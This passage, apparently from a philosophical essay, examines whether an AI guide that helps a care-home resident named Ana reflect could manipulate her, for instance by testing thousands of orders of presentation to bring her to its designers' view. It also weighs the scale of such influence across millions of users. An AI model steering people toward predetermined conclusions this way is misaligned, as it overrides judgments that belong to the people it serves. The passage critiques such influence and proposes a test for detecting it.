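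Good intentions aren't enough, though. On Claudia Mills's account, manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad, disguised as good ones. By that standard, a guide would not be manipulating Ana if its designers sincerely approved of comforting lies and it offered only reasons they thought were good. But if the guide had searched thousands of orders of presentation for one that would bring her to its designers' view, they would still have settled a question that was hers to settle.

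The guide and a human teacher also differ greatly in degree. Few teachers can predict where a student will end up, and none can try out thousands of lessons on a copy of the student first. Most people also have many teachers, friends and books, with different aims, and Ana's brother may well bring up whatever the guide left out. If millions of people reflect with the same guide, its preferences push them all the same way, and their friends may have talked to it too. Comparing the guide with a human tutor, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education, therefore sets a low standard, because a guide that steered Ana as hard as a partisan tutor would count as having no influence.

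Ana could ask whether a teacher, friend or guide would have put the questions in the same order if that order had led her to disagree with them. She can probably guess the answer for an old friend from years of arguments, but for the care home's guide, someone would need to run it from many different starting judgments and see whether it ever led to Truth.
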